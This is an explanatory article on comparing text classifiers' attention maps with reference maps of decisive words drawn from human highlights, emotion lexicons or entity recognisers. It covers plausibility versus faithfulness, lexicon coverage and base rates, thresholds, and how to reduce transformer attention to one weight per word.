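# Testing Whether a Text Classifier's Attention Falls on the Words People Treat as Decisive

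## Attention maps, marked words and the question the test asks

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a restaurant review, or the emotion that a news story is likely to evoke in its readers. Many neural network classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word a number called its attention weight. This weight sets how much the word contributes to the model's summary of the text. The weights are easy to display as a heat map, and when the dark patches fall on "terrible" or "delicious", it is natural to feel that the model is using the right evidence.

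Researchers check that impression by comparing the attention weights with a list of words that people consider decisive. Either readers highlight these words in the text, or software picks them out by looking for emotional words and names. The comparison produces an agreement score, which is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because agreement with people does not establish what caused the model's output.

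### How an attention layer produces its weights

Most of the classifiers in this line of work are recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. The network turns the $i$-th word into a vector $x_i$ (a list of numbers) and combines it with the hidden state $h_{i-1}$, a vector that summarizes the earlier words, to get a new hidden state $h_i$. A bidirectional network also processes the text backward and joins the results of the two passes, so $h_i$ contains information from the words on both sides.

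A text of $T$ words therefore gives $T$ hidden states, while the final layer of the classifier needs a single vector. An attention layer supplies it by taking a weighted average. A common version, which Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, used on restaurant reviews, works like this:

$$s_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp(s_t)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i h_i$$

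The left-hand formula turns each hidden state into a single score $s_i$, using numbers $W$, $b$ and $v$ that the network learns in training. The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one. The last formula multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results to get $c$, which the final layer uses to predict a label.

Other versions differ mainly in how they compute the score. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives a general form in which the score compares each hidden state $h_i$ with a query vector $Q$. The score can be $v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 Q)$, or the dot product of $h_i$ and $Q$ divided by $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the dimension of the vectors. In question answering, $Q$ encodes the question. A review has no question, so the model either omits $Q$, as in the formula above, or replaces it with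 something like the last hidden state.

The table uses the review "The soup was cold and bland" with made-up scores. Its last row marks the words a person might call decisive.

| | The | soup | was | cold | and | bland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s_i$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Attention weight $\alpha_i$ | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Reference map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

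For example, the weight for "bland" is $e^3$ divided by the sum of all six exponentials, or 20.1/33.2. The row of weights is this text's attention map.

Softmax never returns an exact zero, so even "was" gets some weight, and a rule that counts every word with a non-zero weight as "attended" would normally count them all. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores: halving every score in the table lowers the weight of "bland" from 0.61 to 0.38, although the words keep the same ranking. Each weight $\alpha_i$ multiplies a hidden state, not a word. In a bidirectional network, the state at "soup" contains some information about "cold", two words later, so a large weight on "soup" may be passing along information about the temperature.

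The training data doesn't mark which words deserve weight. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $v$, along with the rest of the network, only to bring the predicted labels closer to the correct ones. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, called it "simply fortuitous" that some of the resulting maps make sense to people. The comparison is worth making because training doesn't guarantee a match.

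### What the marks stand for

A reference map assigns a one to each word that somebody takes to be decisive, called a marked word, and a zero to every other word. In the soup review, the attention map and the reference map agree fairly well. "Bland" is marked and has the largest weight, but the unmarked word "soup" has a larger weight than "cold".

The comparison is appealing because it gives a score averaged over a whole test set, which is harder to cherry-pick than individual examples. Papers that present attention as a way to see how a model works have often relied on a few hand-picked heat maps, and readers can't tell how typical those are.

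The test depends on what people's marks mean, which is less settled than a row of ones and zeros suggests. Either "cold" or "bland" would be enough to show that the soup review is negative, so neither word is strictly necessary. Someone asked to mark the fewest words that reveal the verdict will mark one of them, while someone asked to mark all the evidence will mark both. Das and colleagues had the same difficulty with images. If a patch showing a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present?", then so is any larger patch that includes the cat, and they found no satisfactory way to define the smallest necessary region in pixels. Words are more natural units than pixels, which helps, but the human attention map still depends on the instruction people are given.

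### Plausibility and faithfulness

Even if a high score means that the model puts its attention weight where a person would, it doesn't follow that the marked words produced the prediction, which is a much stronger claim.

The standard names for these properties are plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An attention map used as an explanation can have either property without the other.

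Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions, because plausible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. But the highlights are designed to have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Such a system would also do better than chance on an overlap test if the model is usually right, since nearly all the words people mark are content words.

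The opposite can happen with the soup review. Suppose most reviews in the training data that mention soup happen to be negative, and the model has learned to treat "soup" as a bad sign. A large weight on "soup" would then accurately indicate what the model relies on. It would also lower the overlap score, because no sensible person would mark "soup" as the reason the review is negative. The attention map would get a lower score for revealing a fault in the model, even though developers want explanations to reveal such faults.

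Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to say which explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. Labels supplied by people have a related defect, because they show what the model *should* do, while an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. A reference map is a label of this kind. Mistaking a persuasive explanation for a faithful one can cause harm. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

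An overlap score measures plausibility directly, and faithfulness at best indirectly. *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, makes the same distinction. It classifies agreement with human highlights as a measure of plausibility, and tests that alter the model's input as measures of faithfulness. One such test deletes the highlighted words and records how much the prediction changes. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, instructs raters to judge plausibility by whether they would select similar words to justify the label. This is close to what an overlap score measures, but not identical, because people can find a highlight convincing even if they would never have chosen it themselves.

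A high score does not establish that the attention map shows the evidence the model uses, even when the classifier is accurate and the task depends on sentiment words. Those two facts make it likely that the model uses sentiment words somewhere, but they would make it just as likely if the map looked completely different, because information about "bland" can reach the final layer through the hidden states of neighbouring words. The map therefore adds little to what the model's accuracy already suggests. Whether attention weights explain predictions at all is a separate dispute, in which Jain and Wallace took the sceptical side.

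Faithfulness is also hard to measure by other means. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers still have to rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and texts, than to expect a yes or no.

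### From blurred pictures to word lists

The method began with images. Das and colleagues studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. To find out where people look, they showed volunteers a blurred picture and had them use a mouse to sharpen the regions that would help answer the question. They tried three versions of the task and checked each by giving the partly sharpened pictures to a second group of people. In the best version, the first group also saw the correct answer. The second group answered 78.7% of questions correctly using the pictures from that version, compared with 80.0% using the full originals, so the sharpened regions contained nearly all the information people needed to answer.

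They then ranked the regions of each picture by human attention and by model attention, and correlated the rankings. They used ranks because a change of scale can make attention weights look peaked or flat. The models' maps correlated with the human maps at about 0.25, compared with zero for random maps and 0.62 between two people. A program that predicts where people look when they view a picture with no question in mind scored 0.50, about twice as high as the models.

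The free-viewing program had scored higher mostly because people tend to look at the middle of a picture, and the program predicted that they would. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model's to 0.11. This reversed the ranking, but it also cut the models' scores by more than half. A large part of the original agreement came from people's habit of looking at the centre regardless of the question, which only the extra comparisons showed.

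In the same year, Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, applied the idea to text, using whole sentences as the unit. They collected 100 audiobook reviews containing 1,662 sentences and asked people how well each sentence explained the reviewer's rating of the story, the narrator's performance and the book overall, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very well". In the pilot they told annotators to disregard purely factual sentences. A list of the main characters, for example, is about the story but doesn't explain why the reviewer liked it. The model was trained on 50,000 other reviews with only their ratings as labels and no judgements about individual sentences.

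On the sentences where the human judgements were most reliable, the model's label matched the human one more than 60% of the time for performance, 33% for story and 26% for the overall rating. A random guess among five labels is right 20% of the time. Pappas and Popescu-Belis also report rates of 71%, 43% and 52% when a neighbouring label counts as a match. Under that rule, a random guess would match 40% of the time when the human label is at either end of the scale and 60% of the time otherwise, so only the result for performance is clearly better than chance. The most reliable sentences made up only 4% to 12% of the total, depending on the aspect. Still, the match improved as the human judgements became more reliable, as one would expect if the model's weights and the human ratings reflected something in common.

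In their slides, Pappas and Popescu-Belis listed individual words as a possible extension of the work. Sen and colleagues did this in 2020, using 15,000 maps of the words that people highlighted in Yelp reviews. *Readers’ affect* (Anoop, Deepak and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of comparison to a model that predicts readers' emotions about news stories, but replaced the human highlights with an emotion lexicon (a fixed list of words with emotion scores) and a program that recognises names. The new reference map took almost no work to produce, but it represented something different. A highlight shows what a person found decisive in a particular text, while a lexicon marks "cold" wherever it appears, whether the text is about soup or beer.

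## Marking the decisive words with a lexicon, an entity recogniser or human highlights

Anoop and colleagues build their reference map by going through the text in order and marking each word with a one if it is in an emotion lexicon or the entity recogniser tags it as a name, and with a zero otherwise. Applying this rule requires several choices, and each choice changes which words get a one.

### From text to ones and zeros

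Suppose a positive review contains the sentence "Ana Cruz wasn't disappointed with the soup on Tuesday". The table shows how an automatic map of this sentence is made, and what a reader might highlight instead.

| | Ana | Cruz | was | n't | disappointed | with | the | soup | on | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the emotion lexicon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
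| Word in a name or date | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Automatic reference map | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A reader's highlights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is tokenising, or splitting the text into words. Some tokenisers split "wasn't" into "was" and "n't", while one that splits only at spaces keeps it whole. If an earlier cleaning step has removed the punctuation, the text contains "wasnt", which few lexicons include. The reference map and the attention map need the same split. Otherwise, numbers at the same position in the two maps can belong to different words.

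The program then looks up each word in the lexicon by its exact form or by its lemma, the form under which a dictionary lists it. Exact matching misses "disappoints" if the lexicon has only "disappoint". Lemma matching finds it, but can also reduce the "moving" in "a moving speech" to "move". Stricter matching also requires the same part of speech, so that "mean" counts as an adjective (unkind) but not as a verb. Some lexicons include phrases, which a word-by-word search misses. To find them, Badaro, Jundi and colleagues (2018), in *EmoWordNet*, looked up sequences of up to three words.

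For names, the program runs a named entity recogniser, a model trained to find names such as those of people, places and organisations. Recognisers rely partly on capital letters and punctuation, so it is safer to run them on the original text and transfer the results to the cleaned version. Anoop and colleagues used the recogniser from spaCy, a software library whose English models also pick out dates, quantities and sums of money. "Tuesday" is therefore marked as decisive unless the researcher restricts the entity types, which the rule in their paper does not do.

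An entity recogniser returns "Ana Cruz" as a single name, but the map of decisive words has a separate entry for each word. The usual solution is to mark every word in the name, but then long names count for more than short ones. "Department of Social Welfare and Development" produces six marks, including one on "of" and one on "and". The alternative is to treat each name as one unit so that all names count equally, but then the attention map must also combine the words in each name by adding up their weights.

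Finally, the program combines the marks. Anoop and colleagues put emotion words and names into one map, so a high score can't show which of the two the model attended to. Using two separate maps would show this with almost no extra work. In the example, the combined map marks four of the ten words, and only "disappointed" is among the reader's choices. The map leaves out "n't", although the sentence would be a complaint without it.

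Human highlights need no lookup, so the program only has to assign a 1 to each highlighted word. When several people have highlighted the same text, the researcher still has to decide whether to mark words highlighted by at least one person, by a majority or by everyone. Stricter rules mark fewer words.

### How the lexicons were made

The lexicons in this line of work differ in whether anyone ever judged the words in them. For DepecheMood++, nobody did. Araque, Gatti and colleagues (2018), in *DepecheMood++*, computed it from 53,226 articles on Rappler, a news site that lets readers click on the emotions a story gives them. The eight options are afraid, amused, angry, annoyed, don't care, happy, inspired and sad. If $f_{w,d}$ is the normalised frequency of word $w$ in article $d$, and $p_{d,e}$ is the share of that article's votes that went to emotion $e$, then the raw score of the word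 for the emotion is

$$m_{w,e} = \sum_d f_{w,d}\, p_{d,e}$$

A word scores highly for anger if it occurs often in articles that made readers angry. Happiness gets far more votes than the other emotions, so Araque and colleagues then rescaled the scores for each emotion and made each word's eight scores add up to one. "Dead", for example, scores 0.29 for sad, 0.18 for angry and 0.17 for afraid.

This procedure selects words by frequency, whether or not they are emotional. A word that occurs evenly across all kinds of articles is still included, with a score of about 0.125 for every emotion. The English version has about 165,000 words with no minimum frequency, 37,000 with the minimum of 10 occurrences that Araque and colleagues chose, and 10,000 with a minimum of 100. The lexicon resembles a news site's vocabulary, with an emotional profile for each word, more than a list of emotional words.

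EmoWordNet expands the first DepecheMood, which was built in the same way from a smaller set of Rappler articles. Badaro and colleagues looked up DepecheMood's 37,771 lemmas in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words into sets of synonyms. They gave each set the average score of the DepecheMood words in it, then assigned that score to the set's other members. They repeated this until no new words turned up and the scores settled, which brought the total to 67,738 terms. The method can spread a score to words only distantly related to the original. For example, "bonding" appears in one synonym set with "soldering", so the score for "soldering" reflects the emotions that Rappler's readers felt about articles containing "bonding". Because DepecheMood++ and EmoWordNet share this source, similar results with the two don't amount to independent confirmations.

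The scores in the NRC Affect Intensity Lexicon come from human judgements. In *Word Affect Intensities*, Mohammad (2017) started with words that an earlier lexicon linked to an emotion, or that occurred unusually often in tweets with hashtags like #angry. Annotators saw four words at a time and chose the ones most and least associated with an emotion. Each word appeared in eight groups, and four people judged each group, so every score is based on 32 judgements. The score is the share of times people picked the word as the strongest minus the share of times they picked it as the weakest, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When Mohammad split the judgements into two random halves, the scores from the halves correlated at about 0.91.

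This version has close to 6,000 entries for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Each entry pairs a word with an emotion, so there are fewer distinct words than entries. Mohammad (2020), in *The NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon (NRC-EIL)*, describes a later, renamed version with eight emotions and close to 10,000 entries. The scores are reliable, but the choice of candidate words also matters, and many of them came from an earlier lexicon. Close inspection of that lexicon found a large number of troubling entries, according to ISLRN's *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (2021), a registry entry for a revised edition.

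For sentiment with only positive and negative labels, many papers use the opinion words from Hu and Liu (2004), *Mining and Summarizing Customer Reviews*. They labelled a small set of adjectives by hand and extended it with WordNet. According to the Socius guide to sentiment dictionaries, they started with 30 words and repeatedly searched synonyms and antonyms to find the polarity of more words. The list has since grown to include nouns, verbs and common misspellings. Lecture slides from Shanghai Jiao Tong University list 6,786 words in total, but 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words, which add up to three more, presumably because three words are in both groups.

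### Coverage is not the share of marked words

Anoop and colleagues tested three of these lexicons on their datasets before choosing which to use. REN-10k and RENh-4k contain 10,272 and 4,000 short news texts from Rappler, each a headline with its abstract. SemEval-2007 is an older public set of headlines that six readers scored for emotion. The table shows each lexicon's coverage, which is the percentage of a dataset's distinct words that the lexicon contains.

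| Lexicon | Where the scores come from | Size | REN-10k | RENh-4k | SemEval-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepecheMood++ | Readers' votes on whole articles | 37,000 words at the recommended setting | 80.26% | 88.11% | 94.69% |
| EmoWordNet | DepecheMood, spread through synonyms | 67,738 terms | 53.03% | 67.13% | 86.50% |
| NRC Affect Intensity | People's comparisons of words | Close to 6,000 entries | 9.66% | 13.67% | 20.28% |

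They picked DepecheMood++ and EmoWordNet because these had the highest coverage. For a reference map, that is a reason to reject them. The map is supposed to separate the decisive words from the rest, and a lexicon that contains nearly every word leaves almost none unmarked. High coverage would be a sensible criterion for predicting emotions from a lexicon, since a word without a score contributes nothing to the prediction.

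Anoop and colleagues found that in texts where the model predicted poorly, it gave high attention weights to words like "says", "year", "almost" and "since", and they blamed the errors on attention to such insignificant words. But DepecheMood++ almost certainly contains words as common as "says" and "year", which easily pass its minimum of 10 occurrences in 18 million words of news. The automatic map would then mark these words as decisive, and the model would get credit for attending to them.

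Coverage still doesn't give the base rate, the share of a text's words that are marked, because it counts each distinct word only once. If only "cold" is on the list, then in "The soup was cold and the bread was cold and the tea was cold", one of the seven distinct words is marked (14%), but three of the fourteen total words are marked (21%).

The gap can be large in a real dataset. REN-10k has 305,160 words, of which 27,749 are distinct. DepecheMood++ covers 80.26% of the distinct words, so about 5,480 are missing from it. With that coverage, the lexicon could mark anywhere from 7% of the text, if each word it contains occurs just once, to 98%, if each missing word occurs just once.

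The high end is much more likely, since the words missing from a lexicon of frequent words are mostly rare. Araque and colleagues measured the share of words covered per headline, which is close to what a reference map needs. In the SemEval headlines, DepecheMood++ covered 85% of the words at the recommended setting and 91% with no minimum frequency. In tweets, it covered 56% and 66% at the same settings, so the same lexicon can produce a very different map in another kind of text. At the recommended setting, lemma matching raised coverage to 88% in headlines but lowered it to 52% in tweets.

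Coverage also depends on how the words are counted. Badaro and colleagues reported that EmoWordNet covers 68.6% of the SemEval data, while Anoop and colleagues found 86.50% for the same lexicon and headlines. Badaro and colleagues had reduced the words to lemmas and kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Such differences make coverage figures hard to compare across papers, so a researcher who wants the base rate should average the finished maps.

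Short texts add a further difficulty because they can leave no unmarked words to compare with the marked ones. After cleaning, the SemEval headlines have about five words each. If a lexicon covers 85% to 91% of words and matches are independent, every word is marked in 44% to 62% of five-word headlines, even before the recogniser adds any names.

A researcher can make a large lexicon more selective by marking only words with a high score for some emotion. In the same paper, Anoop and colleagues ignored lexicon scores below 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in some of the simpler models they used for comparison, but they didn't apply a threshold to the reference map. The right threshold isn't obvious, because each word's eight scores sum to one. Araque and colleagues print seven example words, including "rapist", "funny" and "dead". A threshold of 0.25 keeps all seven, but 0.5 removes them all because their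 highest score is 0.41. A researcher could instead use the NRC lexicon despite its low coverage, since a list of words that people associate with emotions ought to leave most words out.

A threshold would also expose another weakness of DepecheMood++ in this role. Its scores come from readers' votes on Rappler, and the models for REN-10k and RENh-4k also learn to predict readers' votes on Rappler. A word scores high if it tended to appear with certain votes, and a model trained on such votes should learn similar associations. Agreement would then show that two statistical methods found similar patterns in similar data, without any person having said which words were decisive.

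### What a word list misses

Even a selective lexicon ignores context, and negation is the most familiar example. In "not good", the lexicon marks "good" but skips "not", which reverses its meaning. Anoop and colleagues note that lexicon methods handle negation and multiple word senses poorly, though they are discussing emotion prediction, not their reference map.

Systems that predict sentiment from a lexicon can account for this. *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes one that adjusts the scores of words for negation and for intensifiers such as "very". Others add phrases to the list. R Project's *hash sentiment huliu*, an extended version of Hu and Liu's list, treats "too much fun" as negative although "fun" is positive. A map can similarly mark "not" whenever it applies to a listed word, but the simple rule of looking up each word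 separately does not do this. Irony is harder to handle because no single word signals it. In "Lovely, another hour in the queue", the list marks "lovely" as positive, which is correct for the word in general, although here it expresses annoyance.

Many words are emotional in only one of their senses, and the lexicons tend to record that sense. Mohammad told annotators to judge an ambiguous word by the sense most strongly tied to the emotion, so that "mad" meant angry. This makes the scores consistent, but it also gives "present" a joy score of 0.441 and "grave" a fear score of 0.562. A lookup by word alone would mark "present" in "the present government" as emotional. Badaro and colleagues found the same problem with the headline "Apple revs up Mac attacks on Vista". Readers reported surprise, while the lexicon predicted anger, fear, joy and sadness, probably because of "attacks".

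A word's sense can also vary with the subject. An unpredictable plot is good, but unpredictable steering is bad. Liu's research page at UIC, *Opinion Mining, Sentiment Analysis, and Opinion Spam Detection*, lists a 2021 paper on finding lexicon words whose polarity changes between domains. A change of polarity doesn't harm a map that marks positive and negative words alike, but a word that is an opinion in one domain and a plain fact in another does, like "cold" in a review of beer.

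A text that contains opinions on both sides is also hard to mark. "The waiter was charming and the fish was rotten" might come from a negative review, but a sentiment list marks both "charming" and "rotten". Researchers can mark only the words whose polarity matches the label, but they then have to choose between the correct label and the one the model predicted. If the model wrongly called the review positive, "charming" may well be the reason, yet attention to it would count as a mistake under the correct label. The predicted label is therefore better for testing what the model relied on.

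Some decisive words aren't emotional. Hu and Liu quote a camera review: "While light, it will not easily fit in pockets." The complaint depends on "not", "fit" and "pockets", but it would be strange to put "pockets" in a list of opinion words. "We waited ninety minutes for a table" contains no emotional words either, yet it is enough for most readers to judge the review negative. A model that attends to "ninety minutes" has found good evidence, but a test based on an opinion lexicon would lower its score for doing so.

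Marking names is supposed to fill part of this gap. In news, a name can provoke a reaction by itself, and Anoop and colleagues suggest that "Lillard", the surname of an American basketball player, may have brought joy to some readers and anger to others. But a recogniser marks names whether or not readers care about them. It marks both the president and the spokesperson who read out the statement, and in restaurant reviews it mostly marks streets, cities and dishes named after places. Whether names belong in the map depends on the task, and a researcher can check by asking readers to highlight the decisive words in a few dozen texts and counting how many of the names they choose.

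### Replacing human highlights with an automatic map

These faults might matter little if automatic maps still resembled human ones closely enough. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) compared an automatic map, human highlights and a model's attention on the same texts. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "Two men on bicycles competing in a race" implies "People are riding bikes".

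The texts came from e-SNLI, a collection in which people highlighted the words that explain the relation between the sentences. They highlighted 18% of the words, and in the test set 73% of those were nouns, verbs or adjectives. Nguyen and colleagues used the roughly 3,000 test pairs in which the first sentence implies the second. Their automatic map rests on the idea that such pairs contain words with similar meanings, such as "bicycles" and "bikes". For a word $w_i$ in one sentence, it adds up the similarities to the words $v_j$ of the other:

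$$h(w_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \mathrm{sim}(w_i, v_j)\Big)$$

The sum leaves out stop words (very common words such as "the"). The similarity is the cosine between the two words' vectors, and $\sigma$ rescales the results to the range 0 to 1. The model was a pair of bidirectional recurrent networks with an attention layer that compared each hidden state in one sentence with a summary of the other sentence.

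To compare the three, Nguyen and colleagues converted the automatic map to ones and zeros at various thresholds and measured how well the human highlights and the model's attention each matched it. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher value than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Threshold for the automatic map | AUC of human highlights | AUC of model attention |
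|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The human highlights matched the automatic map better than the model's attention did at 85% of the thresholds tested. The model's attention never scored far above chance, and much of it fell on articles, punctuation and other tokens that people ignored. At a threshold of 0.4, both scores dropped below 0.5, so an arbitrary choice of threshold can make agreement look like disagreement.

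The AUC of 0.65 between the automatic map and the human highlights is low partly because the highlights have only two values, which produces many ties, and ties count half. If the automatic map marked 40% of the words and all the human highlights were among them, the AUC would still be only about 0.73. Without the threshold, the automatic map correlated moderately with the human highlights, at 0.52 by value and 0.44 by rank. Squaring 0.52 gives 0.27, so the automatic map accounts for about a quarter of the variation in what people highlighted.

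Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the automatic map correlates reasonably with human judgement and can make evaluation easier where nobody has collected highlights. Their model's attention matched neither the automatic map nor the human highlights well, so both led to the same verdict. But they tested only one model, and deciding which of several models attends more like a person would be a more demanding use of the map. Because the map accounts for only a quarter of the variation, it could get that ranking wrong, especially if one model shares its biases.

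Agreement was also much less consistent for individual sentences than for the collection as a whole. In many sentences the correlation wasn't statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of a mismatch because a ten-word sentence provides few data points. The wide spread across sentences matters more, because it means the automatic map may be adequate for an average over thousands of texts but a poor guide to whether the model attended to the right words in any one of them.

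The result doesn't transfer directly to lexicons. The automatic map of Nguyen and colleagues takes both sentences into account, so the same word can score high in one pair and low in another, whereas a lexicon marks a word the same way everywhere. But emotional words bear more directly on a review's sentiment than similar words in two sentences do on whether one implies the other. A lexicon's match with human highlights could therefore be above or below 0.52, and comparing the two on a sample of the texts being studied would show which. Anoop and colleagues left a comparison with fully human maps to future work, so it remains unknown how closely their lexicon maps resemble what readers would have highlighted.

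## Getting one attention weight per word out of the model

The reference map comes from a lexicon or a group of readers. The attention map comes from the model, and it usually needs some processing before the two can be compared. A recurrent network with one attention layer needs little processing because it gives one weight per position, but the researcher still has to decide how to treat tiny weights and texts of different lengths. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, gives thousands of weights for a single sentence, which the researcher has to reduce to one per word.

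### Zeros, text length and rescaling

Softmax gives every word some weight, so an exact zero in an attention map must come from another source, such as rounding. A file that stores three decimals turns every weight below 0.0005 into zero, and the average weight in a 1,000-word article is only 0.001. Limited precision in computer arithmetic can also turn very small weights into zero. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, this happens when a word's score is about 104 below the highest score in the text, but in a common 16-bit format a gap of about 17 is enough. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, found gaps of up to 14.8 between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model, and up to 32.7 in the larger Gemma 7B.

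Programs process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones with blank positions, which should get a weight of exactly zero. The researcher has to delete these positions from both the attention map and the human map. Otherwise each one counts as an unmarked word that correctly received no attention, which can inflate the agreement score.

Finally, a researcher may treat weights below some threshold as zero. Veličković and colleagues note that an item can count as contributing when its weight exceeds a small value, which may depend on the number of items. Researchers who report words with "zero attention" should state which of these sources produced the zeros, because the hit rate depends on it.

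The threshold needs to take length into account because the weights of a text sum to one, which makes the average weight in an $n$-word text $1/n$. Veličković and colleagues proved that the largest weight must shrink too. If all scores stay within a range of width $\delta$, then every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \;\le\; \alpha_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

The upper limit on a word's attention weight comes from the case where its score is as high as possible and the softmax sum is as small as possible. In the attention layer that Sen and colleagues used, the learned numbers in $v$ limit how far apart two scores can be, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1.

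In the six-word soup review, "bland" had a weight of 0.61. If the review had another 94 words, each with a score of 0, that weight would fall to 0.16, even though the score for "bland" would be unchanged and the word would still rank first. With a threshold of 0.2, "bland" would count as attended in the short review but not in the long one.

Min-max scaling removes this effect by subtracting the smallest weight in the text from every weight and dividing the result by the difference between the largest and smallest weights. In the soup review, "bland" becomes 1, "soup" 0.33, "cold" 0.09 and the other three words 0. The 94 extra words would not change these numbers, because the softmax sum cancels out.

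Min-max scaling sets the lowest weight to 0 and the highest to 1 in nearly every text, even when the model's attention is almost even. Weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 become 0, 0.33 and 1, which looks like a strong preference. Multiplying each weight by the number of words avoids this. A value of 1 then means an average share, and nearly equal weights all stay close to 1.

Another option is to count a fixed share of the words as attended. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) compared human highlights in 2,446 clinical reports with the tokens (words or pieces of words) above the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles of attention. A percentile cut-off applied within a single text adapts to the text's length, but it selects some words as attended even when attention is spread almost evenly.

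### What a weight at a position covers

Rescaling can't separate a word from its neighbours, because each weight applies to a hidden state that mixes them. In "Ana Cruz wasn't disappointed with the soup", the model processes "n't" before "disappointed", so the state at "disappointed" may already represent the reversed meaning. The lexicon marks "disappointed", so a large weight there counts as agreement, even though the model may be using the whole phrase.

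The final state of a forward-reading network has been updated by every word in the text, so in an extreme case the model could put nearly all its attention weight on the closing full stop and still base its prediction on "bland". The overlap score would then be very low, although the model used the word a person would mark.

### Heads, layers and word pieces

A transformer repeats this mixing many times. Each layer gives every token a new vector, computed from a weighted average over the tokens in the text. Every token therefore has its own row of attention weights, and the rows form a table. Each layer produces several of these tables in parallel, each computed by a part of the layer called an attention head.

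The standard version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a 20-token sentence, each of the 144 heads produces a table of 400 weights. That makes 57,600 weights to compare with a reference map of at most 20 entries.

BERT also adds a classification token at the start of the text and a separator token at the end. A BERT classifier usually predicts the label from the classification token's final vector, so a common way to get a single attention map is to average that token's row of attention weights in the last layer over the heads.

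The result still has one weight per token, and BERT splits rare words into several tokens. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) analysed Wall Street Journal text in which BERT split about 8% of words. The paper adds up the attention that a word's tokens receive and averages the attention that they give to other words, so that each word's row still sums to one. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) uses the same rule. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead gives each word the highest weight among its tokens.

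The rule for combining the weights of a word's pieces can change how words rank. Suppose a model splits "unseasoned" into three pieces with weights of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05, while "soup" has 0.12. The sum (0.21) puts "unseasoned" first, but the maximum (0.10) and the mean (0.07) put it behind "soup".

Summing the weights of a word's pieces favours words with many pieces. If the model spread its attention evenly over the tokens, a three-piece word would get three times the weight of a one-piece word. Unusual names often have several pieces, so summing can raise agreement with a reference map that marks names even if the model gives their tokens no more attention than others. Taking the mean removes this advantage, though the word weights then need rescaling to sum to one. Computing the score under both rules shows whether the choice affects the result.

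### Tokens that absorb attention

Much of the attention goes to special tokens and punctuation rather than words. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. That token occurs twice in a passage of up to 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64. The early layers often attended to the classification token, and the deepest layers often attended to full stops and commas.

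Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when it has no suitable word to attend to. The weights have to sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. To test this explanation, they estimated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's output. From layer 5 upward, changing the attention to the separator made little difference, so a large weight can have little effect on the output.

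Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 200 studies and describes sinks in many kinds of transformer. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

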